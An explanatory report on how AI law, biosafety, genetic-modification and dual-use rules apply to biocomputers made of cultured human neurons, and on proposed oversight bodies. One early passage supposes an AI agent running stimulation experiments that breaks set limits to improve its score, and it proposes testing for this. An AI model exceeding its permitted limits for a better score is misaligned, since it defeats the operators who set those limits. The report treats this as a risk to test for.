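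The neurons do not affect whether AI law applies. A chatbot with a neuron culture attached is an AI system under the EU Act because of its language model, and the company must tell users they are dealing with an AI. Training a 350-million-parameter model takes far fewer operations than the legal thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If a developer attached neurons to a model above a threshold, the developer's existing duties would still apply.

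AI can also run the experiments. BioLLM's developer says that an AI agent designs stimulation patterns, monitors the culture's health and repeats the cycle around the clock without human help. Hill similarly proposes using a language model to design and improve the training of organoids. Fischer and colleagues would forbid their agent from designing any stimulation.

Safety tests for AI agents are directly useful here. Testers could give the agent a simulated culture and check whether it respected the limits, even when breaking them would improve its score. The BioLLM system stops automatically if more than 40% of channels are lost, and it enforces pulse-strength limits outside the model. These are sensible precautions, but the developer chose them and can remove them.

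### Should the law treat them as AI?

The Commission's clause is the clearest official step towards regulating biocomputers as AI, and few authors go much further. Iyer (2024), in *Is OI the New AI?*, argues that organoid computing raises many of the questions that courts already face with AI. US copyright law, for example, requires a human author, and Iyer asks whether a donor might have a claim to a work made by "their" brain tissue. The donor's claim seems weak, because authorship depends on creative choices and the donor made none.

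In *Brains in a Dish*, Marshall (2025) also compares the two fields and expects similar disputes over ownership, but does not propose applying AI law. The comparison is limited because an AI model has no cell donor.

Others want rules designed for the technology. Hartung and colleagues call for a governance framework developed through open international deliberation. Sirbu and Floridi want standards that combine biotechnology and computing rules, so that companies don't face two separate sets of rules with a gap between them. In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposed best-practice guidance for neural organoids in the short term, followed by a new approach to regulating emerging biotechnologies.

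AI law helps with one of Iyer's questions, who should be responsible for a biocomputer's mistakes when many people have handled the cells. The EU Act places most duties on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, and some on the organisation that uses it. That division works whether a chip or a culture made the error. For high-risk systems, component suppliers must also agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs. If a vial of stem cells counts as a component, the cell supplier would have to explain how its batches differ.

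## What do biosafety rules control in such a system?

Biosafety rules exist to stop biological material from infecting people or escaping into the environment. A biosafety officer is therefore concerned with what might be growing in the system, rather than with what it will do, which is the AI tester's concern. The neurons themselves do not infect anyone, but a chip of human neurons could contain a virus the donor carried, a virus that engineers used to alter the cells, or bacteria that got into the nutrient fluid.

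### Risk groups and containment levels

Biosafety officials sort bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites into four risk groups. Group 1 microbes do not normally make healthy adults ill. Group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and usually treatable. Group 3 includes the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, a disease that can kill but responds to treatment. Group 4 includes the Ebola virus. In the draft biosafety policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the criteria include how many infected people die, how small a dose infects, and whether vaccines or treatments exist.

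The four biosafety levels set requirements for the laboratory and its staff. At level 1, staff can work at an open bench with a sink nearby. Level 2 adds restricted access, trained staff, and a ventilated hood, called a biosafety cabinet, for work that could splash or create droplets. At level 3, air must flow into the room to help keep airborne material from drifting out. At level 4, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into a sealed cabinet.

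A microbe's risk group and the biosafety level of the laboratory often have the same number, but they don't have to. A group 3 microbe may need only a level 2 laboratory if the task is safe enough, while a task that sprays droplets may need more protection than the matching level provides.

American laboratories take these levels from a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH publish together. The foreword on CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* page calls the manual advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document". It becomes binding when a funder or employer requires compliance.

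Institutional biosafety committees do much of the daily work. NIH requires one at each institution it supports that does genetic engineering research. A draft NIH policy of August 2026, open for comment until 19 October, would extend the committees' work to all biohazards. Each committee would need at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and could approve a project for up to three years. It would have to adopt plans for spills and waste and publish its minutes and incident reports online. The institution would have to train its staff and have an official who inspects the laboratories.

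The incident-reporting rules focus on infection. Suppose a technician cuts her hand on a chip of human neurons, and a doctor gives her preventive HIV drugs because the cells might carry the virus. The institution doesn't have to report this to NIH unless she becomes infected. But if a laboratory worker may have caught an infection from the work, the institution must tell NIH within 24 hours.

### Where human cells fit

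Human cells are hard to classify on a biosafety scale meant for microbes, because they are alive but not infectious in themselves. In its guidance, the University of Hong Kong rates the vast majority of cell lines as low risk but warns that a small number could carry viruses because of how scientists derived them. According to Stanford's safety office, a culture known to contain a microbe takes the same biosafety level as the microbe.

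An appendix to the 2009 edition of the US manual, CDC's *Working with Human, NHP and Other Mammalian Cells and Tissues*, describes the risk of infection from cell cultures as low in general but higher with cells from humans and other primates. UT Austin's *Guidelines for Working Safely with Human Cell Lines* explains that this edition recommended level 2 for all human and other primate cells. The manual therefore treated healthy human neurons like a group 2 microbe, in case they contained a virus that nobody had looked for. The current edition relies mainly on a risk assessment of each experiment.

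Institutions apply this caution differently. The University of Rhode Island's *Guidance on the Use of Human Primate and Mammalian Cell Lines* (2026) lets its committee require level 2 practices for any human cell line, even if the supplier considers it safe at level 1. The University of Barcelona's *Containment measures with cell cultures* also puts well-characterised human lines at level 2, but for human nervous tissue it only recommends containment "appropriate to the potential risk". That entry probably refers to tissue taken from people's brains, which can carry infections that neurons grown from a tested stem-cell line would not.

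The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces a separate rule that protects workers from infections carried in blood, such as HIV and hepatitis B. Unlike NIH's requirements, this rule applies to private employers whether or not they take public money, so it matters more to a biocomputer company.

OSHA changed its mind about how this rule applies to cell lines. In August 1993 it told the American Biological Safety Association that the rule did not cover established human lines if laboratories protected them from outside contamination. Joseph Coggin, a microbiologist and member of the association, objected that the main danger was an infected donor, whose virus would already be in the cells when they arrived. He estimated that one in 250 American tissue donors might have HIV.

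OSHA (1994) accepted the point in a revised letter, which excludes an established human cell line from the rule only if tests show it to be free of HIV, hepatitis viruses and other recognised blood-borne infections. A qualified scientist must make that judgement, and the employer must keep the evidence on file. Cells taken directly from a person's tissue, and cultures grown from them, remain under the rule unless testing clears them.

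iPS cells do not quite match either of the letter's categories, which are twelve years older than the method for making them. The letter defines a cell "line" as cells made immortal by mutation or by a virus such as Epstein-Barr, and a "strain" as cells that divide only a limited number of times. iPS cells divide indefinitely without that kind of transformation, and the neurons made from them do not divide at all. In practice the mismatch matters little, because testing can take either kind of cell out of the rule.

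A company that buys a tested stem-cell line needs little more than a file of test results, but one that collects its own blood samples has to follow the whole rule at that stage, including training staff and offering them hepatitis B vaccination.

### Genetic modification

Biocomputer companies often modify their cells, for example with reprogramming viruses, the NGN2 gene or a gene that makes the cells glow. Whether genetic engineering rules then apply to the neurons depends on the method and the country.

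In the United States, current NIH rules exempt synthetic genetic material that cannot copy itself, is not designed to insert itself into DNA, and does not produce a potent toxin, according to Middle Tennessee State University's summary *Experiments that are Exempt under NIH Guidelines* (2026). Reprogramming cells with short-lived synthetic RNA could meet these conditions, but using a virus that inserts new genes into the cells' chromosomes would not, and usually needs a committee's approval.

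The draft policy would count more methods as genetic modification, including RNA reprogramming, because its definition covers any introduced genetic material that a cell can read to make a protein. But it would also make review easier. Today the full committee must review a project, while under the draft a single member could approve research on well-characterised cell lines (NIH, 2026). The policy would apply only to research with a known or potential risk to human health, and a committee might decide that a tested line of neurons poses none.

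The European directive on genetically modified micro-organisms in containment (2009/41/EC) uses a different definition, which counts animal cells in culture as micro-organisms. A human neuron with an added gene is therefore legally a "genetically modified micro-organism". Britain's 2014 regulations use a similar definition. Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 covers any living biological entity modified by gene technology.

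| | What brings cultured neurons under the rules | Who must comply | Who oversees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (current NIH rules) | Engineered genetic material, with exemptions | Institutions that receive NIH support | The institution's committee and NIH |
| European Union | Genetic modification | Anyone who keeps the cells in containment | National authorities |
| Great Britain | Genetic modification | Anyone who keeps the cells in containment | The Health and Safety Executive |
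| Australia | Genetic modification, with lighter rules for low-risk work | Anyone who works with the cells | The Gene Technology Regulator and local committees |

Biosafety rules depend on how the cells were made, which may have nothing to do with what the cells can do. For example, two racks of neurons might play the same game equally well. Engineers made the first by inserting the gene NGN2 into stem cells. They made the second using only chemicals, starting from a stem-cell line whose reprogramming left no foreign genes behind. In Britain, the genetic modification regulations would cover only the first rack.

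### A sealed unit in a data centre

A company in Ohio that takes no federal money could buy a tested iPS line, insert NGN2, grow neurons on chips and seal them into 20 units. It could then move the units to an ordinary commercial data centre and sell computing time.

Moving the units is simple because transport rules do not count cells as an infectious substance if they are unlikely to contain anything that causes disease. If the company flew frozen stem cells to a customer instead, they could fall under a separate entry in international air rules for genetically modified organisms, which may apply even to harmless ones. The dry ice in the box is also classed as a dangerous good and may require more paperwork than the cells.

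Once the units are in the data centre, hardly any biosafety rules apply. The NIH requirements do not bind a company without NIH support. The CDC manual is advisory. OSHA's blood-borne pathogens rule does not cover a cell line that has tested free of those pathogens.

If the company had skipped the tests, OSHA's rule might apply to the engineer who changes the cultures but probably not to the rest of the staff. OSHA's *Bloodborne Pathogens Standard (General Industry)* (2006) covers only workers who can reasonably expect contact with blood or other potentially infectious material. OSHA (1992) told a law firm that it does not generally count maintenance and cleaning staff outside health care among them. A cleaner who mops around a sealed rack is a clear example of someone the rule leaves out, but an engineer who opens a unit and handles the fluid is a much closer case.

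The officials most likely to visit are those who inspect any data centre for fire and electrical safety, and no biosafety official would come routinely. OSHA can inspect any workplace it covers, usually after an accident or complaint, and could then ask for the test results.

A university that owned the rack might not get a biosafety inspection either. The draft NIH policy would cover all biohazard research at an institution that receives NIH funding, but only in laboratory settings, which it defines as facilities at biosafety levels 1 to 4. A rented room in a data centre has no biosafety level, so the university could classify it as a level 1 or level 2 laboratory, or argue that the policy doesn't apply. This looks like one of the "inadvertent gaps in oversight" that NIH asked the public to point out.

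More of the rules would still apply to the rack in Europe, because the directive covers the activity wherever it takes place. Its definition of contained use includes storing, transporting and disposing of modified cells. In Britain, the company would have to assess the risk of the NGN2 neurons, take advice on that assessment, and notify the Health and Safety Executive before using the data centre for the first time. An inspector could then visit. If the neurons had no added genes, these duties would not apply, and only general workplace safety law would remain. Australia also counts transport and disposal as dealings with a modified organism, although it exempts much low-risk work with human cell cultures from licensing.

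The most likely accident is that a pump fails or the power goes out and the neurons die. The nutrient fluid is warm and contains sugar, so bacteria or mould may grow in it if they get in, and anyone who opens the unit should wear gloves. A spill of tested cells endangers the electronics more than the staff.

Disposal is the most frequent biosafety task, because the cultures last six months at most. If DayOne installs 1,000 units in Singapore, someone will have to discard at least 2,000 cultures a year. In Ohio, neurons from the tested line would not count as infectious waste under OSHA's rule, although state laws on medical waste vary. A careful company would still treat them with bleach or steam, as a level 2 laboratory does. In Britain, the company would have to kill modified cells by a method it had shown to work. Once the cells are removed, the empty box is electronic waste.

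### What a biosafety review leaves out

A biosafety committee would assign the same containment level to two chips made from the same vial of stem cells, even if one sat in an incubator and the other spent four months in a closed loop, learning to steer a robot.

The draft NIH policy lists what an assessor must consider: the nature of the biohazard, any genetic modification, and how people will handle the material, including whether they will use needles, create droplets or grow large volumes. The list does not include learning, and it does not need to, because training neurons does not make them more infectious.

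The biosafety assessment also doesn't depend on what the system is used for. Under the draft, researchers need new approval for a change that could affect the original assessment. Using a new virus to insert genes would need approval, but retraining the same culture from playing Pong to flying a drone would not. A customer who never touches the cells has no role in the assessment.

Whether the tissue can suffer is irrelevant to biosafety. The safest way to dispose of a culture after an experiment is to kill every cell in it, and the choice between bleach and steam depends on which kills more reliably. Even if a neural organoid became a sentience candidate, a technician following the biosafety plan would dispose of it like a flask of skin cells.

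Under biosafety rules, the donor matters only as a possible source of infection. A laboratory can satisfy OSHA by showing that a cell line is free of HIV, without showing that the donor consented. If testing revealed HIV in an anonymous line, the laboratory would know how to contain the cells, but nobody could tell the donor.

The draft explicitly allows institutions to give their biosafety committees responsibilities beyond the policy's scope, and the committee at the University of Louisville already covers established human cell lines and material that could raise dual-use concerns. A university could therefore have its committee record which cultures its staff train and for what purpose. But the required members are chosen for their knowledge of containment and the local community's interests, so they might be no better prepared than the ethics committees to judge sentience.

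### Research that could be misused

Biosafety deals with accidents, whereas biosecurity deals with theft and deliberate misuse. Dual-use research, which has a good purpose but whose results could help someone cause serious harm, is mainly a biosecurity problem.

Scientists use neural organoids to study brain infections, and the report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference warns that organoids could also be used to develop weapons that target the nervous system. Nobody at the meeting wanted to ban research on pathogens in organoids, since it may lead to treatments for devastating brain infections. Several participants wanted the existing dual-use rules to cover this research.

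US biosafety rules were already changing. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to suspend federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more harmful. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, lists two steps the agency took to implement the order, in May and June 2025. Forty projects that NIH and other funders suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the new rules.

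The lasting replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026 and supersedes the 2024 dual-use policy and three older ones. It forbids federal funding for research on a biological agent that could have serious consequences for society and would bring about any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. If a project only might do so, a single independent panel for the whole government must conclude that it does not meet this definition before it can be funded. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

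As the Asilomar participants wanted, the policy replaces a list of named agents with a general definition, so it applies whether scientists study a microbe in an organoid, a mouse or a flask. But it covers only biological agents, which it defines as microorganisms, infectious materials, toxins from living sources, or components of these that can cause harm. Neurons on a chip are none of these, so training them is not gain-of-function research, however much they learn.

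The policy defines life-science research to include any use of living organisms or their products, which should cover cultured neurons. If an American university applied for federal money to build a biocomputer, the lead scientist would still have to state in writing that the project does not involve dangerous gain-of-function research. The panel may audit up to a quarter of such statements each year, so a biocomputer project could be among those checked.

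Supporters of tighter control have criticised the wording. In the Chinese report, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for stricter oversight of risky pathogen research, says the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. In organoid laboratories, it would hamper studies of how viruses damage the developing brain, where researchers may not know in advance whether the policy covers an experiment. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting the work.

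Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the independent panel are in place.

The policy reaches private work mainly through institutions that also take federal money, which must report potentially dangerous projects even when others fund them. It "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funds to set up equivalent oversight but does not require it, though not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding or contracts. An interagency group is to examine privately funded research, but stopping such research entirely would take an act of Congress. A company that infected organoids with a virus using only its investors' money would still have to follow the separate federal rules on possessing agents listed as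 the most dangerous, but it could decline the new review if the virus was not on that list.

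## What new oversight has been proposed?

Most people who have proposed new oversight of lab-grown neural tissue want guidance, which a company could ignore, and they mainly have medical research in mind. A few would use the law instead, either by treating some tissue like a laboratory animal or by banning its commercial use as a computer.

### A standing international body

On 6 November 2025, *Science* published *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid* (Pașca et al., 2025), in which 17 scientists, ethicists and lawyers, including Paola Arlotta and Hank Greely, called for a continuing international process. They argued that it should be continuing because the field moves so fast that new developments will soon challenge any conclusions. The process would collect and share information about organoids, assembloids and transplants into animals, promote discussion of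 the ethics, and offer guidance when researchers need it. They left open whether an existing organisation or a new one should run it.

Four days later the Asilomar Conference began, and participants spent three days discussing what such a process would do. The debate over editing human genes in ways that children would inherit gave them a cautionary example. From 2015 the World Health Organization, several national academies and other groups studied the question and broadly agreed that such editing was still too risky. But their guidance only partly matched, and nobody had clear responsibility for monitoring the field. One participant said that few organisations, if any, still follow the subject.

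The Dana Foundation, which sponsored the meeting with Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, released the Asilomar Conference report on 3 September 2026. Participants proposed that the future body track publications, conferences and funding to spot new abilities early; regularly bring together scientists, ethicists, patients, funders and journalists; write concrete guidance; advise local committees on difficult cases; and engage the public. Tracking would help most where work is spread across laboratories, because no local committee sees all of it.

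Participants also agreed on seven design principles. They want the body to be international, with authority spread across regions, and open to many disciplines and value traditions. It should work transparently, put little burden on researchers, react quickly, tolerate uncertainty and have lasting funding. Some of these aims conflict, because a body that asks researchers for minimal paperwork will learn little about what they are doing.

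Some conference participants wanted review triggers, which are combinations of size, complexity and function that would make an ethics review compulsory. Under the conference's plan, academics would work out these triggers in a separate discussion, and work on the practical guidelines would usually go ahead without them. A two- to three-year multistakeholder project would produce a first draft of the guidelines, covering animal welfare in transplant studies, consent for new uses of cells, dual-use research, communication and the move to treatments. That list does not include the welfare of tissue in a dish, so the first version may well contain no review trigger for a biocomputer.

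The working groups generally preferred guidance to binding rules. Some participants thought the body should be ready to recommend regulation if guidance failed, but should not regulate anyone itself. Journals could ask authors for proof of ethics review, funders could require grant recipients to follow the guidance, and professional societies could expect the same of their members. The main objection is that a company selling computing time does not need to publish papers, win grants or join a professional society. Supporters can reply that an advisory body could start work in many countries without waiting for their parliaments, and that much of the tracking requires no legal powers because papers and conference talks are public. Such tracking works for university research, but it would miss a customer's private experiments on a rented culture.

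Participants did not settle who would run the body, who would choose its members or who it would answer to. The World Health Organization and UNESCO have global reach but face geopolitical constraints, professional societies mainly serve their members, and a new organisation would have no reputation to help it raise money. As funders, governments may want to avoid controversial topics, donors can lose interest, and industry has a conflict of interest, because a biocomputer company would be paying for advice on its own products.

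### Guidance first in Britain

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics decided in May 2026 that it would be premature for Britain to legislate. Its working group gave two main reasons. Current organoids are models of brain tissue and too unlike real brains to need immediate legal protection. Parliament also works slowly while the science moves quickly and unpredictably, so a law written for one technology could soon be out of date or miss a closely related one.

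The working group acknowledged that waiting also has risks. Without clear limits, scientists may be unsure what they can do, and a scandal could push Parliament to pass a hasty law. The Council's first recommendation is therefore that the government prepare options for regulating emerging biotechnologies in general. For example, Parliament could set criteria in advance and regulate a technology once it meets them.

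One objection is that if a government waits for evidence of sentience, it will act only after laboratories have made sentient tissue. Ministers would address this by preparing the law early, but the recommendation sets no deadline for them to do so.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics made eight other recommendations. It said an alliance of tissue banks, regulators, funders, journal editors and neuroscientists should write guidance on best practice. Tissue banks should refuse requests from abroad if British law or accepted ethical standards would not permit the proposed use. Funders should pay for research into what the British public thinks. Institutions, including commercial ones, should log every organoid project and update the entry when plans change, and the organisations involved should discuss how to collect this information nationally. The Home Office should update its 2016 guidance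 on putting human material into animals. The last two recommendations concern consent forms and accurate communication.

For biocomputers, the most important part of the guidance would be its list of markers of possible sentience. A marker would trigger closer ethical review, without implying that the research was wrong or had to stop. The Council's examples of what could count include connecting the tissue to a computer system that lets it interact with its surroundings, and an experiment's aim, such as reproducing responses to pain. Under the stem-cell society's categories, by contrast, connecting a culture to a game does not change its category.

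Scientists disagree about whether any marker of sentience works, but an unreliable marker does less damage if it triggers a review rather than a ban. A false alarm would take up some of a committee's time, whereas a ban could end a useful experiment. Either rule would still miss sentient systems that the marker fails to detect.

The Council's recommendations might still not cover the CL1. They are about "neural organoids and similar models", which are three-dimensional tissues, while the CL1 uses flat or slightly layered cultures. A flat culture in a closed loop would therefore have one of the suggested markers without clearly being covered. The guidance's writers could fix this with a single sentence.

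The Council wants the guidance to be useful to private companies, partly because they may have no ethics committee, but nobody could force them to follow it. The working group also found no obvious organisation to host the national record and no way to make anyone submit data to it without a change in the law. Cell suppliers might help by making registration a condition of sale, although a company could buy its cells elsewhere or make its own line.

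Work on the guidance has begun. According to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026), the Nuffield Council convened a meeting where participants agreed to form the alliance, with the Council as coordinator. The guidance should cover what organoids can and cannot do, sentience, ways to monitor research, possible updates to regulatory guidance, and public engagement. The association agrees that Britain needs no new primary legislation for now. The July announcement gives no publication date for the guidance and does not mention computing.

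### A regional consensus with a developer among its authors

The Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group grew out of a two-day symposium in Singapore in November 2024. Ishida and colleagues set out its eight recommendations, which would not create a new body or a specific rule. They ask researchers, institutions and policymakers to:

- base ethical debate on scientific evidence
- prepare for future abilities such as sentience
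- compare organoids with related cases, including animals and AI systems
- set clear standards for consent
- keep the possibility of consciousness open
- develop ethical rules and regulation, and harmonise them across countries
- limit hype
- work across disciplines and cultures

The group's most useful idea for biocomputers is to require stronger justification the closer an experiment brings tissue to sentience. Researchers would have to show that their aim is important, that the method serves it, that no better option exists, and that the method does not go further than the aim requires. These requirements would not apply to experiments on tissue with no plausible sign of sentience.

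Suppose two laboratories want to use the same sentience candidate, one to test an epilepsy drug and the other to detect card fraud. The epilepsy team may be able to show that no other model responds to the drug in the same way. The fraud team would almost certainly fail the test, because ordinary software can already detect card fraud. The test would therefore be much harder for commercial computing projects to pass than for medical ones, even though it never mentions computing.

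Ishida and colleagues leave open whether a statute or non-binding guidelines should govern the field, so companies might not have to take the test. They acknowledge that they did not cover the integration of organoids with computers extensively, but say this is "not a shortcoming" because general principles have to come first.

Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, which sells biocomputers, is one of the paper's six joint first authors, so he helped write recommendations that mostly leave his company's product area for later. Including him is reasonable because few people know more about how these cultures behave. Julian Koplin, who has argued for limits on organoid research, is also a joint first author, and the paper reports broad agreement in a large group. But the group submitted the paper in August 2025, five months after the CL1 went on sale, so computing was no longer a distant application.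 The National University of Singapore, which hosted the symposium, has since taken delivery of a rack of 20 units.

### Animal-research law and age limits

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that Jonathan Birch and the philosopher Heather Browning suggested in 2021 that the law on animal research should cover organoids. As Ishida and colleagues describe this view, tissue might need protection once its organisation could plausibly support sentience. In Britain, this would place both private companies and universities under a licensing system with inspectors.

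British animal law requires researchers to replace animals where they can, use as few as possible, and reduce suffering. A company that wanted to use protected tissue to play Doom would fail the first requirement, because an ordinary computer can play the game, but a team studying how a brain disease disrupts learning might pass.

The law also relies on inspectors and vets who can recognise distress in a mouse. Nobody knows what distress looks like in neurons in a dish, so a limit on suffering would be hard to enforce. Supporters can point out that Parliament protected crabs and octopuses despite uncertainty about what they feel, although researchers can at least study how crabs behave.

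The Council itself objects that nothing yet needs this protection. If the law applied only to sentience candidates, it would place little burden on laboratories with simpler tissue, but somebody would have to decide which tissue qualifies, and every laboratory with borderline tissue would want a decision before starting work.

In 2020, Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed setting the limit by comparison with a fetus at the stage when consciousness becomes plausible. An age limit is easier to understand than a list of markers, and it gives committees a number to apply. China's guidelines set no such figures, although Ishida and colleagues describe them as including "complexity caps".

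The proposal depends on measuring how developed the tissue is, since time in the dish is a poor guide. Work on Harvard's long-lived organoids suggests that researchers could measure this from gene activity and chemical marks on DNA. Those measurements show how mature the cells are, but not whether the cells form anything like a fetal brain.

The comparison with a fetus does not work for most biocomputers. Neurons made with the gene NGN2 skip most of normal development, so the flat layer they form does not correspond to a fetus of any age. An age limit would also treat a culture that had spent six months in a closed loop the same as one that had spent six months in an incubator.

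### A ban on "brain farming"

The most restrictive proposal comes from *Brain farming*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. The writer defines brain farming as making money from new forms of consciousness by having them compute, and notes that the chief executive of Cortical Labs wanted the company "to be like Nvidia", the leading maker of AI chips.

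The campaign wants an immediate moratorium on the use of living neural tissue as commercial computing infrastructure. The writer does not think today's devices are sentience candidates, but argues that problems would follow once a lot of money depended on their not being candidates. Companies would want more capable tissue, careful firms would lose business to careless ones, and evidence of suffering would arrive when it was most expensive to accept. The writer compares this to factory farming, which grew too large for people's concern about animals to stop it.

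This argument about timing is serious, and the field's small size gives it some support. Cortical Labs had raised about 10 million dollars when the CL1 appeared, so a moratorium would cost investors far less now than in ten years. Evidence for the prediction that commerce drives companies towards more complex tissue is mixed so far. Cortical Labs has made its cultures smaller, while FinalSpark wants its organoids to live longer.

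The main objection to the moratorium is that it would stop a business that even the campaign thinks is probably harming nobody. It would also be difficult to define what is banned, because a customer can rent the same unit to test a drug or to choose words for a chatbot. And if only one country banned the practice, companies could move their racks to another. The campaign replies that waiting for proof of harm allowed factory farming to grow. A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit by letting companies go on selling flat cultures but not computing on tissue that met an agreed marker. People would first have to agree on the markers, which may take longer than the campaign is willing to wait.

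### What developers offer

Cortical Labs proposed its own approach before it had a product for sale. The 2023 Science in Public press release *Does a brain in a dish have moral rights?* announced that the inventors of DishBrain had worked with bioethicists, including Savulescu, on an ethical framework. In his interview with New Atlas, Kagan called the approach "anticipatory governance", which means identifying a technology's likely benefits and problems early, then increasing the benefits and reducing the problems.

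Kagan described a tiered approach in which researchers would first agree on what words such as "sentience" mean, then find markers that show when a problem has arisen, and only then decide what to do about it. According to Kagan, some of the ethicists began as opponents and had written a paper that in effect called for a ban on such research. The company wrote to point out what it saw as errors, the ethicists agreed, and the company then invited them to work together.

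Cortical Labs has brought critics in earlier than most start-ups do, and its laboratory can test proposed markers that philosophers can only discuss. But anticipatory governance does not commit the company to any specific action. Kagan thought it very unlikely that the tissue would become conscious. If it did, he said, testing on it might still be justified, for instance to find a cure for dementia, just as people accept experiments on animals. He did not say whether it would also be justified to use conscious tissue to mine Bitcoin, one of the requests he said the company had received.

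Kagan also said that "no one can regulate this yet because we don't understand it well enough". That is a fair objection to a legal limit on consciousness, which nobody can measure, but not to a register of projects, a record of what customers do to each culture, or a line in a consent form, which don't require a theory of consciousness. The larger problem is that the company would choose the markers, run the tests and decide what to do about the results while selling the product.

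### Leaving the rules as they are

In 2023 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, judged existing regulation adequate for research on organoids in a dish. The argument for this position is that each extra review delays work on brain diseases that have few treatments, even when the tissue feels nothing. Patient advocates at the Asilomar Conference said they did not want research to slow down, but they did want oversight good enough to prevent a scandal that could lose the field its public support.

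The academy made this judgement two years before anyone could buy a CL1. Its view on suffering probably still holds for current devices, because their flat cultures are simpler than the organoids it was considering. But its approval of the rules for research is little help in deciding how to oversee a data centre that rents out neurons to anyone with a web browser.

Even this position requires a new way to collect information for the monitoring that the academy recommended, because Germany's public list of stem-cell projects omits those that use only iPS cells, the usual source of neurons for biocomputers.

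### Two test cases

The proposals differ most clearly when applied to specific devices. Suppose one private company rents out flat cultures of neurons that play games, and another joins cortical tissue to a working brainstem that produces sleep-wake cycles, trains the combined tissue in a closed loop and rents it out.

| Proposal | Flat culture that plays games | Trained tissue with a working brainstem | Could it compel the company? |
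| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International advisory body | Might track it | Would probably advise a special review | No |
| British best-practice guidance | Unclear whether it applies | Closer ethics review | No |
| Sliding scale of justification | No restriction | Company must show a strong reason and no better alternative | Only if a government made it law |
| Animal-research law | Not covered | Licence needed, and probably refused for computing | Yes |
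| Limit by developmental age | No meaningful age | Depends on which part of the tissue inspectors measure | Yes, if a government made it law |
| Moratorium on commercial computing | Must stop | Must stop | Yes |
| Anticipatory governance | Continues | Company decides | No |
| Present rules | Continues | Continues unless someone transplants the tissue into an animal | Only within existing law |

Apart from the moratorium, which would end the service, these proposals barely address the customers who decide what the tissue does. The company that hosts the cultures could most easily oversee these customers, because it already controls every pulse that reaches the cells. It could log who used each culture, for how long and with what stimulation, and show the log to a reviewer. A customer who wanted to train the same culture every day for months would then have to explain why to someone other than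 the company selling the time.

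## Are AI safety regimes or biosafety regimes better placed to govern them?

AI regulators are better placed to deal with what a device controlled by neurons does to people, and biosafety officials with what the cells might carry. Neither is well placed to protect the donors or the tissue, or to notice how fast the field is growing.

A regime here means a set of rules, the officials who apply them and the tests they use. To control a danger, the officials need a trigger, which is a fact that obliges someone to act, such as a positive virus test. They also need a test that shows how serious the problem is, the expertise to interpret the result, and the legal power to stop the work.

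### Danger by danger

In this table, "neither" means that neither AI rules nor biosafety rules provide the item. Where another body partly fills the gap, the table lists that body.

| Danger | Trigger | Test | Expertise | Power to stop the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infection or contamination | Biosafety: untested human cells, a known microbe or, in some countries, added genes | Biosafety: virus screening and checks for microbes | Biosafety | Biosafety, but weak over American firms without public money |
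| Misuse in dangerous biological research | Biosafety and biosecurity, if the work involves a harmful agent | Biosafety and biosecurity: expert review of each project | Biosafety and biosecurity | Mostly public funders, plus the agencies that control the most dangerous agents |
| Harmful behaviour of a device the tissue steers | AI law for high-risk uses, and machine-safety law | AI and product testers: trials of the whole device | AI and product testers | AI and product-safety regulators |
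| Use against donors' wishes | Neither; some tissue banks check before releasing cells | Neither; a bank can compare the planned use with the consent form | Neither; banks and ethics committees have it | Neither; a bank can refuse to supply |
| Suffering of the tissue | Neither; animal law applies only if the tissue is in a live animal | Nobody has a reliable one | Neither; some consciousness researchers have part of it | Neither |
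| Growth that nobody counts | Neither | A simple count would do, but nobody has to make it | Either could keep a register | Neither |

Counting the filled cells in the table would be misleading, because some dangers are closer than others. A tested cell line is unlikely to infect anyone, and cultured neurons have so far steered a robot dog on a simple map, but not a machine in a crowd. However, companies are already adding units that no public body counts, using cells from people who probably never heard of such computers. These are the two closest dangers, and neither regime has a trigger for them.

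The second row leaves out military misuse, which Ishida and colleagues warn is possible with organoids joined to machinery. The new American policy on high-risk biology covers only harmful biological agents, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems built solely for military purposes, so neither would cover a weapon that used neurons to recognise targets.

### The case for AI regulators

Researchers have grown neurons outside the body since the early twentieth century, and ordinary laboratory rules dealt with the hazards. In a biocomputer, the tissue also learns from feedback and acts on something. The argument for AI regulators is that if the new risk comes from this learning and behaviour, the people who already assess learning systems should assess biocomputers too.

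However, learning alone, such as getting better at Pong, does not make a culture more dangerous. The danger depends on what the culture's output controls, so AI regulators have a good claim to oversee a robot or a credit-scoring service that runs on neurons, but a much weaker claim to oversee every culture that learns.

The law should not depend on what a computer is made of. If a warehouse robot runs over someone's foot, the injury is the same whether silicon or neurons steered it, and a manufacturer should not escape its duties by replacing a chip with cultured neurons. The European Commission took this view when it counted biological systems that compute as machine-based. In its guidelines, it also tells officials to judge each system by its specific characteristics and not to apply the definition of an AI system "mechanically".

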